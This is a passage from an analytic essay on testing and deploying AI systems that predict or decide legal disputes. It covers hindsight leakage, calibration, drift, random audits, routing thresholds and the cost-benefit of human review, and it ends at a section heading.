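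Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tested whether a model's forecasts drew on its memory of later events. They had Qwen3.5-35B predict 100 US Supreme Court cases as if the rulings had not yet come out. They split its stated reasons into single claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and measured how much each one affected the prediction. When the model was only told to respect the cut-off date, 11.7 per cent of the reasoning that drove its predictions came from after that date. A stricter system, which checked every claim and discarded the late ones, halved that to 5.9 per cent, while the forecasting score barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.818. When the model ranked shares before the 2020 pandemic, the same system cut the score from 0.704 to 0.613, so the model had been using hindsight there.

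This suggests that recall adds little to legal forecasts, though the test could have missed some of it. The legal score is one minus the squared error of the forecast, so a model that answered "50 per cent" every time would score 0.75, which leaves little room for the score to fall. The method also examines only the reasons the model writes down, and a model that remembers the result can still argue for it from old precedents.

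Ovcharov tested whether the models had memorised decisions from their training data by comparing their accuracy on older and newer decisions. All nine models were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Memory probably doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy fell no more for two Llama models whose training had certainly ended before 2025 than for the others.

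Web search is a larger risk. Zhang and colleagues gave three models a search tool that returned only pages dated before the cut-off, and tested them on questions settled after the models' training ended. Between 17 and 19 per cent of the decisive reasoning still came from later information, because websites edit old pages and show the wrong dates. Anyone testing on past cases should switch search off.

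The surest test is to run the model on live claims without showing anyone its predictions. The court stores each prediction when the claim arrives and compares it with the ruling months later. Because the ruling has not been made when the model predicts it, neither the claim documents nor the model's training data can contain it.

### Compare with the commonest outcome and with people

A model's accuracy means little until it is compared with the score from always guessing the most common outcome. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model was right in 77 to 82 per cent of them, depending on its instructions. The Court had found a violation in 77 per cent, so always answering "violation" would have been right in as many cases or one fewer.

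| Test | Model | Model's accuracy | Always guessing the commonest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, freedom of expression | GPT-5.4 | 77–82% | 77% |
| Lera and colleagues, US civil cases | Decision trees | 61% | 45% |
| Ovcharov, French decisions, facts only | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 32% |

The baseline for judging a model's accuracy must come from the test cases. In the American data as a whole, the most common outcome was a loss for the plaintiff, at 44 per cent, but among the later cases used for testing it was settlement. A simpler model is a harder baseline to beat than the most common outcome. When Lera and colleagues gave their decision trees only basic facts, such as the type of case and the parties, accuracy was 58 per cent. Adding the full text, similar past cases and the records of judges and law firms raised accuracy by three percentage points.

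Comparing a model with people is fair only if both get the same information about each case, as they did in the Employment Tribunal study. The two experts' score of 0.51 shows that a tribunal's decision is hard to predict from a 60-word summary, but not that a classifier would beat a tribunal judge who has the evidence and has heard the witnesses. The experts were doctoral students specialising in employment law, and unlike the classifier they had not learned from 32,000 labelled outcomes how often each kind of claim succeeds.

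Legal experts often predict rulings wrongly, even in their own field. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) cites a study of the 2002 term in which they wrongly predicted 34.7 per cent of the Court's unanimous decisions. A model that forecasts better than lawyers is therefore useful to a party deciding whether to settle. For a court that wants software to decide claims, the better comparison is with a second judge who decides the same file without seeing the first judge's ruling. If two judges agree on 88 per cent of files, a model that matches the recorded outcome on 87 per cent has scored about as high as that test can measure.

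### Check calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 90 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right. Testers can check this by sorting the test cases into bands by stated confidence and counting the correct predictions in each band. In a band of 200 cases around 90 per cent, a calibrated model should get about 180 right, give or take eight for chance. If only 160 are right, the model makes twice as many mistakes as its confidence implies.

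When the model of Lera and colleagues gave the plaintiff more than a 90 per cent chance of winning, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and when it gave more than a 90 per cent chance of losing, it was right 95 per cent of the time. It made such confident forecasts at only about one filing in twenty, and for cases in the middle of the range it was right about half the time. So a model with a modest overall accuracy of 61 per cent can still identify a small group of cases that it gets almost entirely right. The 61 per cent is also calculated over filings rather than cases, which gives more weight to long cases, the hardest ones.

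A calibrated model can still be useless. If a model gave every freedom-of-expression case a 77 per cent chance of a violation, it would be perfectly calibrated on the Strasbourg test but would not distinguish stronger cases from weaker ones. The test report should therefore state how many cases fall in each probability band as well as how many predictions were right.

Language models need extra care because a stated confidence such as "90 per cent sure" is itself generated text. Testers can correct these figures using held-out cases. If claims marked 90 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time, a stated 90 should be read as 80. Each type of claim should be corrected separately, since overconfidence on one type and underconfidence on another can cancel out when the types are pooled.

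### Why fluent reasons prove little

A language model can also explain its decision, and a reviewer may be tempted to treat a good explanation as a passed test. To examine this, Raina and colleagues had three senior law students and three AI graders (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) compare GPT-5.4's reasoning with the Court's own and rate how complete it was, from 1 to 5.

The AI graders agreed with each other far more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI graders share a pattern of their own and cannot replace people.

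Part of the mismatch comes from the students, who gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 and were within a point of each other 87 per cent of the time, which leaves little variation for anyone to match. The AI graders agreed with each other more than the students did, but not on conciseness (0.08, against 0.11 for the students). The study doesn't prove that the AI graders were wrong, but it does mean that their agreement with each other is no evidence that they are right. A supplier who offers such scores should therefore first show that they match those of experienced lawyers.

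The ratings were also almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct. Reasoning averaged 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones. This may be because the form of a good answer is easy to learn. The Court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate and whether the measure was necessary. GPT-5.4 went through nearly all of these steps without being told to. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, it followed the steps but missed the practical point that decided the case, that prison staff could not check masses of photocopies. It also relied on a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned.

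The reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. GPT-5.4 worked through thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning on each case, and OpenAI does not release that text. A better test is to change one decisive fact in the file, such as the date of a payment, and see whether the outcome changes. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the claimant's town, should not affect the outcome.

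### Accuracy over time

A model that passes every test at launch can still lose accuracy through drift, and Ukraine's courts give an extreme example. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) collected 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021) and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model much smaller than today's chatbots, predicted from the facts section of each decision whether the court granted the claim, granted it in part or dismissed it. The table gives the macro-F1 of the large general version.

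| Trained on | Tested on 2008–13 | Tested on 2014–21 | Tested on 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–13 | 68 | 54 | 41 |
| 2014–21 | 73 | 66 | 51 |
| 2022–26 | 69 | 64 | 59 |

The model trained on pre-war decisions scored 27 points lower on the newest ones. About nine points of that drop arose because the newest cases are harder for any model, since even the one trained on them scored only 59. The other 18 arose because the first model's training data was old.

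Performance fell only when a model trained on older decisions was tested on newer ones. The model trained on the newest decisions did better on pre-war cases than on cases from its own period. Ovcharov's explanation is that law accumulates, so recent decisions still apply old rules, while pre-war decisions contain nothing about martial law.

Ovcharov then trained one model on the three periods in turn. In date order, its score on the newest cases rose from 42 to 61, and it kept what it had learned about the oldest. In reverse order, its score on the newest cases fell from 62 to 50. The gap is large, though it comes from two runs in date order and one in reverse. A court that retrains should finish with its latest cases. Training on the older periods added little to the score on the newest cases, as the model trained on 2022–26 alone had already scored 59. The older cases are worth keeping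 if the court still receives claims under the older rules.

The scores may include some leakage. A word-counting method averaged 80 on the same task, far above the neural models, and Ovcharov thinks it picked up explicit outcome phrases. But it also lost 28 points between the first and last periods, so the drift doesn't depend on the choice of model. Few countries change as abruptly as Ukraine has, so the decline would probably be slower elsewhere, except where a new statute suddenly changes one area of law.

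### New law applied to old cases

Large language models can make the opposite error and apply law that is too new. Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events happened, so a 2023 judgment about a 2016 guarantee may depend on a statute that is no longer in force. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error using 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after a new Civil Code had replaced several older statutes. Half of the judgments cited the old statutes and half cited the new code. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the facts and claims from samples of these cases and had to name the provisions that applied.

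Each model's score measured how far the provisions it cited, and the versions of them, overlapped with the court's. Every model scored above 70 per cent on new-law cases and below 25 per cent on old-law cases. In most errors, the model applied the Civil Code to events that the old law governed.

The models made these errors despite knowing the relevant law. They correctly identified which statute a provision came from at least 88 per cent of the time, and they scored above 80 per cent on questions about when each law applies. More reasoning did not reliably correct the errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 3 per cent on old-law cases at every effort setting. A short prompt to consider when the events took place helped more. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 14 per cent to about 50, and GPT-5.4 at its highest effort from 24 to 42, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 10.

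Even with the reminder, most answers to cases under the old law were poor, and an average over all cases would hide this as old cases become rarer. After any change in the law, a court should therefore keep a separate test set of claims that arose before the change, for as long as such claims keep coming in.

### Random audits

Once a system decides real cases, nobody knows the right answers unless someone checks. Appeals and complaints come only from people who noticed a mistake and had the means to contest it, so they show little about the other decisions. A random audit covers those too. The court draws decisions at random, and lawyers decide each file afresh without seeing the system's answer.

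If the true error rate is p, the chance that n sampled decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. So if a sample of 300 contains no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. For error-free samples of other sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions sampled.

| Decisions sampled, all correct | True error rate is probably below |
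|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and three errors raise it to about 2.6.

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on the volume. In a procedure the size of Latvia's, with some 205,000 applications a year, it would mean about 2,000 wrong rulings. The calculation also assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they miss half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below 2 per cent. A type of claim that makes up 1 per cent of the caseload will supply only about three files in a sample of 300 drawn from all claims, so rare types need samples of their own, as do groups of parties whose error rates might differ.

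### When to retrain and when to stop

The court should set its error limits before launch, when nobody is yet relying on the system to keep a backlog down. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 1 per cent and audits 300 decisions every quarter. A system exactly at the limit would average three errors per audit and would produce seven or more in only about 3 per cent of audits. Seven or more errors are therefore a reason to stop using the system. If an audit finds between one and six, the court should draw a larger sample before deciding what to do.

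| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| Seven or more errors in an audit of 300 | Halt, and return the work to people until the cause is clear |
| One error that software would repeat, such as a ruling against someone who never received notice | Halt that type of claim at once and trace every case with the same fault |
| A new statute or leading judgment takes effect | Halt the affected claims that day; restart once the model passes tests on claims under both the old and the new law |
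| Confident predictions are right less often than stated | Correct the confidence figures; retrain if accuracy has also fallen |
| The mix of claims changes, or the share of confident predictions falls | Audit the new kinds of claim; retrain if the errors gather there |
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | Repeat every pre-launch test before switching |

The 1 per cent limit is only an example, and a court deciding evictions might want a much lower one. Changes in the mix of claims give the earliest warning because they appear before any judge has ruled. A retrained model has to pass the pre-launch tests again, on cases not used in the retraining.

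A court can halt a system only if people can take over the work. If it has moved its clerks elsewhere, it will be under pressure to keep a faulty system running.

### Fewer human decisions to learn from

Retraining a model requires fresh rulings by people, and automation reduces the number of those rulings. Suppose a model decides 95 per cent of claims for a certain late fee, always awarding it, and judges decide the rest. The judges come to think the fee unfair and start refusing it. The next year's records contain 95 awards for every 5 refusals, and a model retrained on all of them will learn that the fee is due. It will also score very well on an accuracy test drawn from the same records, because most of the labels are the model's own past answers. The old rule can therefore survive long after the judges have abandoned it, an effect often called legal lock-in. A milder version can arise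 without fully automated decisions, as with China's FaXin.

Leaving the machine's decisions out of the training data removes the worst of the problem, if every record states who decided the case. But the remaining human rulings are unusual because they come from contested claims and cases that dragged on. Lera and colleagues found that the cases still open at a late stage were the least predictable from the start. A model trained only on such disputes may misjudge routine ones.

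Lock-in has limits, because legislatures can still change the law, and the Chinese results suggest that language models take up a new statute too readily. Routine debt claims also seldom produce new legal principles. The danger is losing the changes that begin when judges see many similar files and notice that something is wrong, as Estonian judges did with payday lenders' use of the fast payment procedure. If no judge reads the files, such a pattern could go unnoticed for years.

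The audit sample can supply part of what is missing. If judges decide the sampled files afresh and give reasons, 300 files a quarter produce 1,200 human rulings a year on ordinary claims. That is too few to train most models from scratch, but enough to test a model every year and to show when judges have begun to decide a type of claim differently. These rulings can affect the law only if they replace the machine's rulings in the cases themselves and higher courts can review them.

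## Choosing which disputes and which cases to automate

A model can pass every test on one type of dispute and be unsuitable for another. The operator therefore has to choose which types of dispute to open to automation, and then which cases of those types the software may decide without a person. The choice of type depends on the volume of claims, the kind of evidence, whether both sides take part, how much harm a mistake does, whether it can be undone, and how much the law leaves to judgement.

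### Volume, evidence and participation

Automation has fixed costs. If lawyers audit 300 decisions a quarter by deciding each file again from scratch, they decide 1,200 files a year, however many claims arrive. A tribunal with 2,000 claims a year would save work on at most 800 of them and would still have to pay for a test set. The same costs would be small relative to the caseload of a debt procedure the size of Latvia's.

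Busy courts also tend to make decisions that affect fewer people beyond the parties. *When and How Should Courts Use AI* (2024), an essay on constitutional questions in the United States, argues that AI is easier to defend in the lower federal courts than in the Supreme Court. The lower courts have far larger caseloads and far fewer resources for each case, and district court rulings set no precedent. If the Supreme Court adopted an AI system's mistake, every court in the country would have to follow it.

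Automation also requires the decisive facts to be in the case file. An unpaid invoice usually leaves a trail of documents, but a dispute over what two people agreed on the telephone may depend on which of them the judge believes. The American Arbitration Association therefore started its AI arbitrator on disputes that the parties argue using only documents.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web access on 259 disputes that fit these criteria well. The disputes came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on public events under written rules. If traders dispute a result, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on it. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 90 per cent of the disputes, Qwen Max in 89 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88, but GPT-4o in only 78.

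These scores may be too high. The researchers told the models to search only for information from before the vote, but Zhang and colleagues found that later information gets past such limits. The vote is also a doubtful standard of correctness. In a market with over $200 million of trading, the token holders infuriated many traders by deciding that the dark jacket, shirt and trousers Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit were not a suit. Written rules and public facts did not settle what "suit" meant.

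Undefended claims may be harder to automate than they look, because silence can mean that the debtor agrees, never opened the letter, or does not know that the loan broke the law. Polymarket also treats silence as agreement, since a proposed result becomes final unless someone stakes money to challenge it in time. Traders disputed only 558 of about 140,000 events. This is reasonable for Polymarket because many people watch a market and stand to lose money if the result is wrong, whereas a debt claim has only one person on the other side, who may not be following it.

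Language models also need an opponent because they may accept a false account of the law. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had a recent model answer questions like those judges asked in an American appeal about TikTok. When a question misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model accepted the misstatement and argued from it. In an undefended claim, nobody corrects the creditor's account of the law, so the software has to check whether the claim is lawful, as the Los Angeles tool for default judgments is meant to do.

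The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether it can be corrected in time. A marketplace that refunds the wrong buyer can take the money back or absorb the loss. Wrongly ordering an eviction, or moving a child from one parent to the other, does damage before any appeal can correct it.

### Rules and standards

A rule ties a result to a fact that people can check. For example, a claim fails if the creditor files it more than six years after the debt fell due. A standard calls for a judgement, such as whether a price was reasonable. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have run two experiments on how models and judges handle rules and standards.

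For the first, they reused a case from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). In that study, 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal in a war-crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the case varied whether the precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges. The rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, yet their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

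That effect was estimated from about 15 judges per defendant, so its size is uncertain. The finding that precedent has little influence is better supported, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no precedent effect among 299 judges from seven countries. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, who, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was.

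In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, which decided it as the students had. They then tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

The second experiment is reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024). Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious claim about a car accident. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The accident had happened in one state, and both parties lived in the other. Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires the law of the place of the accident. Others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where a standard calls for the law of the state with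 the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied which state the accident happened in and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 and several other models. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the paper, lists how often each model chose the legally correct state.

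| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

So only some models follow rules strictly. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party this time.

The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, though it is unclear how much more often. According to a summary of Klerman and Spamann, they followed it about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. If the two groups were of similar size, an overall figure of 52 per cent would put South Dakota at about 27 per cent. A gap that wide would be strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but Klerman and Spamann call their evidence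 weak at best. One of the figures probably measures something different.

### Error or judgement

The experiments can be read as showing that judges make mistakes that GPT-5 does not, and the details of the car-accident case give this reading some support. Judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule instead, which looks more like habit than good judgement. Klerman and Spamann also found some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

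Posner and Saran prefer the other reading, that departures from the rules are part of judging. Judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and some judges in the car-accident case seem to have avoided a cap on damages. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes another argument from their first paper, that GPT-4o decided like the students and is therefore a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner made the same point to an audience in April 2026 by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

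That argument proves less than it seems to. Judges are better than students at many things, but that doesn't make every difference between them an improvement. In the war-crimes case, the judges' reasons never mentioned the feature that influenced their decisions, so no party could have answered it on appeal. But a judge who openly refuses to apply a damages cap and explains why gives a higher court something to review. A good case for keeping people in charge of standards depends on judges who explain their decisions openly in this way.

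The gap between the reasons judges give and the decisions they make may also explain the models' behavior. Posner notes that language models learn from the "official story" in published opinions. If judges respond to sympathy but write about precedent, a model trained on their opinions learns to respond to precedent. A model trained to predict outcomes could instead learn to respond to sympathy, because its labels record what the judges decided.

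In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran doubt that strict rule-following is desirable in many cases. That may be true of appeals, but it is harder to accept for the lower courts, since payment orders alone made up about 45 per cent of Estonia's civil matters in 2025.

### What a hypothetical leaves out

A test case with a known right answer leaves out much of what makes real cases hard. The researchers fixed the facts, supplied the legal materials and told the judge which question to answer, but real cases don't come prepared this way. In the Chinese civil cases that Huang and colleagues studied, the model also had to decide which law applied, but nobody had pointed out the question. It had to notice that an old statute still governed the events, and GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, mostly applied the new code instead.

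Klerman and Spamann also had to decide what the right answer was. "Most significant relationship" is a standard because reasonable judges can weigh the connections to each state differently. A judge who weighed them differently from the researchers counted as departing from the law. That problem hardly arises under the Wyoming rule, so the results under that rule are better evidence of error.

GPT-5's score of 100 per cent on eight versions of one accident and the judges' 52 per cent do not show how often either would be right across a court's caseload. Nobody in the experiment could appeal against a ruling or criticise it in public, and the possibility of appeal and public criticism may keep judges closer to the law in real life.

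Models can also stop behaving like strict formalists when the task changes. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors with assigned backgrounds in controversial, mostly American criminal cases. The simulated jurors kept their first impressions, and their verdicts followed ideology and affinity. The assigned backgrounds probably explain part of this, but a court still can't assume that a model will ignore an emotional statement just because GPT-4o ignored a sympathetic defendant.

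### Asking a model what words mean

Some judges and scholars hope that language models can make standards and vague terms more predictable. In 2024 Judge Newsom asked models whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He later tried the same thing with "physically restrained". The idea is that a model trained on a lot of ordinary writing can measure how people use a word, which would leave less room for the judge's own preferences. If that worked, many disputes over wording would become suitable for automation.

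Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reply that discretion remains, because someone has to choose the model and word the question, and because deciding how a legal term applies involves value judgements that no survey of usage can settle. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, describe two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the prompt or settings can reverse the answer. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly stable answer may measure the wrong thing, just as a careful survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would not reveal the temperature of the sun.

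Evidence on the reliability gap is mixed. Ho and Martin describe an experiment in which models predicted the consensus meaning of disputed phrases about as well as judges did, but also other research in which models' answers were extremely sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt. They add that developers make undisclosed choices about training, so a judge who treats a model's answer as neutral gives its developer some influence over the law.

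The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* draws on 158,388 pieces of advice from five models about a classic question in contract law, whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if they can fully compensate the other side. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5 was as consistent here as in the car-accident case, but this question has no agreed right answer, so a court that chose either model would in effect be taking a position on it.

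Arbel and Hoffman (2026) offer the best evidence on the other side in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked readers to work out the term from the rest of the contract. Because the parties had written and signed the term, every answer was either right or wrong.

| Readers | Recovered the hidden term |
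|---|---|
| Members of the public | About 50% (twice chance) |
| Experienced lawyers | 59% |
| Large language models | 88% |

The answers stayed the same across different models and prompts. When the researchers rewrote a contract to favour the other party, the models' predictions changed to match, so the models were using the text and not only what is usual in the market. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms and right about 60 per cent of the time on unusual ones, which was still better than any group of people.

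This narrows the epistemic gap for one task, predicting what the parties to a contract would have agreed. It doesn't help with a statute, where there is no hidden text to recover, or with a point the parties deliberately left vague because they could not agree. At 60 per cent accuracy, two in five answers are wrong, and accuracy may be lower in court if unusual deals lead to more than their share of lawsuits.

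Arbel and Hoffman therefore want courts to treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest, a use that belongs at level 2. They also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties name the model in advance. Two companies could use such a clause to stop each other from shopping for a favourable model after a dispute begins. It would not protect consumers, because the merchant who writes the contract would choose the model.

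### Applying the criteria

The table applies the criteria to five typical disputes. The last column gives a judgement of the highest level of automation that makes sense, on the scale from 1 (a person decides unaided) to 5 (a machine makes the final decision).

| Dispute | Evidence | Law | If the decision is wrong | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel that never arrived | Delivery records | Fixed rule | Small loss, easy to repay | 4 |
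| Undefended debt with an invoice | Documents from one side | Mostly fixed rules | Can be serious for a poor debtor; reversible if the case can reopen | 4, if software checks that the claim is lawful |
| Freelancer's fee with a counterclaim | Documents and witnesses | Rules and standards | Moderate loss, open to appeal | 2 |
| Eviction for unpaid rent | Documents, often from one side | Rules with some discretion | Loss of a home | 2 |
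| Where a child lives after a separation | Witnesses and expert reports | Open standard | Harm to the child before any appeal | 2 |

A dispute can also change type while it is under way. If the debtor in the second row replies that the goods were faulty, the claim starts to resemble the one in the third row and should go to a person.

### The routing threshold

Even when a type of dispute is suitable for automation, some cases should not be decided by software. A system can send a case to a person when the software's confidence falls below a set level, called the routing threshold. One way to set the threshold is to compare the expected cost of letting the software decide with the expected cost of human review.

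Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and L the harm that a wrong decision does. Let c be the cost of having a person review the case, and e the error rate that remains after review. If the software decides, the expected harm is (1 − p)L. If a person reviews the case, the expected cost is c + eL. The software should decide only if

(1 − p)L ≤ c + eL

Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

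p* = 1 − e − c/L

Suppose that review costs $60 and that 5 per cent of reviewed decisions are still wrong.

| Harm of a wrong decision (L) | c/L | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| $2,000 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| $20,000 | 0.003 | about 0.95 |

If a mistake on a claim would cost $2,000 and the model is 90 per cent confident, the expected harm of letting the software decide is $200. Human review costs $60 plus an expected $100 of harm, or $160 in total, so the case goes to a person. At 95 per cent confidence, the software's expected harm falls to $100, so the software decides.

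The threshold never rises above 1 − e, however much is at stake, because the reviewers make mistakes too. If a court's reviewers were wrong 15 per cent of the time, the threshold for a $2,000 case would drop from 0.92 to 0.82, so worse reviewing would justify more automation. The court should improve its reviewing before automating more cases. It should also measure e on the cases that the model is unsure of, since people probably find those harder as well.

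When L is below about $133, as it is for very small claims, the threshold falls under 0.5. The model always gives the more likely of two outcomes a probability of at least 0.5, so the software would decide every case, including those where its prediction is little better than chance. Posner objects on principle to automating such close calls. In the April lecture he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A platform handling $20 refunds will probably let the software decide even the close calls.

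In contested litigation, a high confidence threshold leaves little for the software to decide. The model that Lera and colleagues trained on American civil cases was more than 90 per cent confident at only about one filing in twenty, so a threshold of 0.92 would leave people to handle at least 95 per cent of filings. Undefended debt claims should pass the threshold far more often.

### If the confidence figure is wrong

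The formula treats p as a true probability, so it fails if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.96 to its decisions being correct on $20,000 cases but gets only 80 per cent of them right. The software decides these cases because 0.96 exceeds the threshold of 0.95. The expected harm is $4,000 per case, compared with $1,060 for human review, a difference of nearly $3 million over a thousand cases.

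Routing cases by a model's confidence also makes overconfidence worse than a test on all cases would suggest. If the model's confidence is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the cases that pass a high threshold will include more of the overestimates. A court should therefore check accuracy among the cases that pass, separately for each type of claim. It must compare the model's decisions with the legally correct outcomes, which are not always the ones the court recorded.

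Asking a model the same question several times is a poor substitute for a calibrated confidence estimate. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 249 of the 259 Polymarket disputes but agreed with the final result in only 231. So in at least 18 disputes it was consistent and still disagreed with the vote.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict, from the written rules alone, which markets traders would later dispute. Half the markets in the test set had been disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The researchers think that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports. A court that routes a case only at filing would miss such developments, so its software should repeat the check whenever a party adds to the file.

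### What losing costs

The sum claimed is the easiest value to use for L, but it can be far too low for a poor defendant. Suppose a household wrongly loses $500, misses its rent and ends up $5,000 worse off. With L at $500, the threshold is 0.83, so the software may decide a case in which it is 85 per cent confident. The real expected harm of that decision is $750, compared with $310 if a person reviews the case. With L at $5,000, the threshold would have been 0.94 and a person would have reviewed the case.

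Even 0.94 is too low, because the formula assumes that mistakes in either direction do the same harm. A large lender that wrongly loses the claim is out only $500. Let q be the chance that the debtor is in the right. If the software rules against the debtor, the expected harm is 5,000q. If a person decides, a mistake could hurt either side, and the expected cost is

60 + 0.05 × [500(1 − q) + 5,000q]

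The two are equal when q is about 0.018, so the software should rule against the debtor only when it is at least 98 per cent confident. By the same arithmetic, it could reject the lender's claim at only 57 per cent confidence. A court that owes both sides an impartial decision could not adopt the 57 per cent threshold, but it can adopt the 98 per cent one, because the lender then loses only time while a person reviews the case.

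A court rarely knows how much money a defendant has, and asking everyone would slow the procedure down. It can instead set L by type of claim, with a much higher figure for consumer debts than for debts between companies, and let any defendant ask for a person to decide. The balancing test that American courts use for due process weighs similar things: what the party stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of more procedure. Some losses, such as a home or contact with a child, can't sensibly be valued in money, and the court should send every case involving them to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

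## Designing human review and measuring what it adds

Human review helps only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose software drafts 1,000 decisions and 80 of them are wrong. If reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong drafts but introduce errors into 1 per cent of the 920 good ones, they fix 48 errors and add about nine, leaving about 41. If they correct only 10 per cent of the wrong drafts, they fix eight errors and still add about nine, so the court pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with about 81 errors, one more than without review.

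| Reviewers | Wrong drafts corrected | Good drafts spoiled | Drafts changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Catch 60%, spoil 1% | 48 | 9 | 57 | 41 |
| Catch 10%, spoil 1% | 8 | 9 | 17 | 81 |
| Catch 60%, spoil 5% | 48 | 46 | 94 | 78 |

The reviewers in the last row change the most drafts but remove only two errors, so a high rate of overrides (changes to the machine's recommendation, right or wrong) does not prove that the reviewing is good. A low rate does not prove that the model is good either, because reviewers who sign everything, an extreme case of automation bias, override nothing and leave all 80 errors in place.

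If m is the share of drafts that are wrong, d the share of those that reviewers catch and s the share of good drafts that they spoil, review reduces errors only when

m·d > (1 − m)·s

With m at 8 per cent and s at 1 per cent, reviewers must catch more than 11.5 per cent of the wrong drafts to reduce errors overall. That minimum rises as the model improves. If only 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, reviewers must catch 49 per cent to break even, and the good reviewers in the second row would correct 12 drafts and spoil ten. At the $60 per review used earlier to set the routing threshold, each net error removed would cost about $27,000, compared with about $1,550 when 80 drafts are wrong. Reviewing every draft therefore makes less sense as drafts improve, unless reviewers also spoil fewer good ones.

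### Where people step in: the AI arbitrator

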